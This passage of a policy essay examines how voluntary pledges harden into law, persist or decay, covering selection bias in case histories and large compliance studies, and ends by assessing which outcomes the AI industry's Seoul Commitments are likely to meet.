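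The Basel text is soft only between governments, since national regulators turn the standards into binding rules for banks. King and Lenox describe a similar arrangement in the American nuclear industry. Its operators set up their own inspection body, which twice passed its findings to the government regulator. In one case, the regulator ordered a shutdown. In all three examples, an authority with legal powers could act on a non-binding text.

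### Why case histories mislead

A reader can find a good example to support any theory about soft law. The Rotterdam Convention turned voluntary rules on dangerous chemicals into binding law, the Basel standards have lasted as soft law, and the banking alliance fell apart. These examples show how each outcome happens, but not how common it is, because writers do not choose their examples at random.

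Suppose that companies and governments made 100 pledges in the same year. Ten years later, researchers have written about 25 of them, choosing mostly those that became law. The numbers here are invented:

| Outcome after ten years | Pledges | Case histories written |
|---|---|---|
| Became binding law | 15 | 12 |
| Stayed soft, and members still keep to it | 25 | 5 |
| Decayed | 60 | 8 |
| Total | 100 | 25 |

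Only 15 per cent of all the pledges hardened. The share is higher in the 25 case histories, at 12 pledges or 48 per cent, because few people write histories of forgotten pledges, so most of those that decayed are missing.

Governments and companies also tend to use different kinds of promise for different problems. States often choose a non-binding text when a subject is too divisive or uncertain for a treaty. Nash found that trade associations' environmental codes appear in industries that the public considers unsafe or untrustworthy. Anyone who simply compared how different kinds of promise turned out would therefore blame the pledge for the difficulty of its subject.

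This effect can be large. Suppose that 80 of the 100 pledges deal with hard problems and 20 with easy ones, while 100 treaties have the opposite mix. If parties kept 25 per cent of their promises on hard problems and 75 per cent on easy ones, whether or not the promises were binding, they would keep 35 of the pledges and 65 of the treaties. Treaties would look almost twice as effective, even though legal force had made no difference.

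The bias can also work the other way. Members may keep a soft promise because it requires little of them, and a high rate of compliance then doesn't show whether the promise changed anyone's behaviour.

### What larger studies found

Three large studies have tried to look beyond single cases. *Commitment and Compliance* (2000), edited by the American international lawyer Dinah Shelton, examines non-binding norms on the environment, trade and finance, human rights and arms control. The contributors found that states often comply with such norms, sometimes as well as with binding ones. They also found that soft law usually prepares the way for a treaty or fills in the details of an existing one, which makes it hard to know how much of the compliance is due to the soft text.

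*The Implementation and Effectiveness of International Environmental Commitments* (Victor, Raustiala and Skolnikoff, 1998), a collection of fourteen case studies, found that governments usually complied with binding agreements, but often because they had promised only what they already expected to do. Non-binding agreements sometimes achieved more, because governments would accept clearer and more ambitious goals when missing them would not break the law.

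One of their cases was the North Sea. After years of slow progress under binding conventions, ministers from the surrounding countries declared in 1987 that they would roughly halve the nutrients flowing into its polluted areas by 1995. They broadly met the goal for phosphorus but missed it for nitrogen, much of which comes from farms. The declaration worked best where governments could act through sewage plants and detergent rules. Regular ministerial meetings kept up the pressure on governments.

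*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman and colleagues, 2022) combines 224 earlier studies. It covers treaties, not soft law, but its results are a useful check on the assumption that hardening solves the problem. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. In other areas, enforcement mechanisms were the only design feature that seemed able to improve results. Because the studies used very different methods and measured different things, the overall finding is better evidence of a general pattern than of how well any particular treaty works.

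None of these studies counted how often soft law hardens, stays soft or decays, and no reliable count seems to exist. Hardening is probably the least common outcome. Most of the American agreements that Bradley and colleagues collected are routine arrangements for cooperation or sharing information, which few officials would have reason to turn into law. Most agreements between governments therefore probably stay soft, though some must have quietly lapsed.

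For promises by companies, the evidence suggests that decay is more common, especially where nobody checks on the members, but that evidence comes from a small number of well-studied programmes. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) describe researchers as sharply divided over whether voluntary pollution programmes work, with some finding large benefits and others finding none, or even harm.

### Which conditions AI pledges meet

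The cases suggest several conditions that make each outcome more likely. AI pledges meet some from every group.

| Condition | Outcome it favours | Do AI pledges meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| The promise is to follow a procedure that careful companies already use | Hardening | Yes, for publishing a safety framework |
| A legislature can act without waiting for other countries | Hardening | Yes, in several American states and the EU, but Congress is deadlocked |
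| Members benefit from keeping the promise even if others break it | Staying soft and working | In part. Protecting a model from theft also protects the company's investment |
| Somebody regularly compares members and publishes the results | Staying soft and working | In part. METR and other outsiders do this, but no official body does it for the Seoul text |
| Keeping the promise costs more when rivals break it | Decay | Yes, for the promise to stop |
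| Belonging to the group creates a legal or political risk | Decay | To some extent. Four AI companies already face an antitrust suit over an alleged agreement to slow down |
| Nobody is responsible for noticing a lapse | Decay | Yes, for the 2023 and Seoul texts. The 2026 accord has a government task force |

The promises in the Seoul Commitments will therefore probably have different outcomes. The promise to publish a framework has already hardened. Promises to test models and guard them against theft could last without a law, because breaking them may damage a company's business. The promise to stop is the least likely to last. Anthropic dropped a similar commitment from its own policy in February 2026, which is an early sign of decay.

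The Seoul text as a whole looks more like Responsible Care in the 1990s than like the banking alliance, because companies have stayed on the official list even when they did not keep their promises. The stable list is weak evidence that the commitments are working. Banks left their alliance because membership had become risky, whereas an AI company can stay on the Seoul list without filing a report, paying a fee or answering a question.
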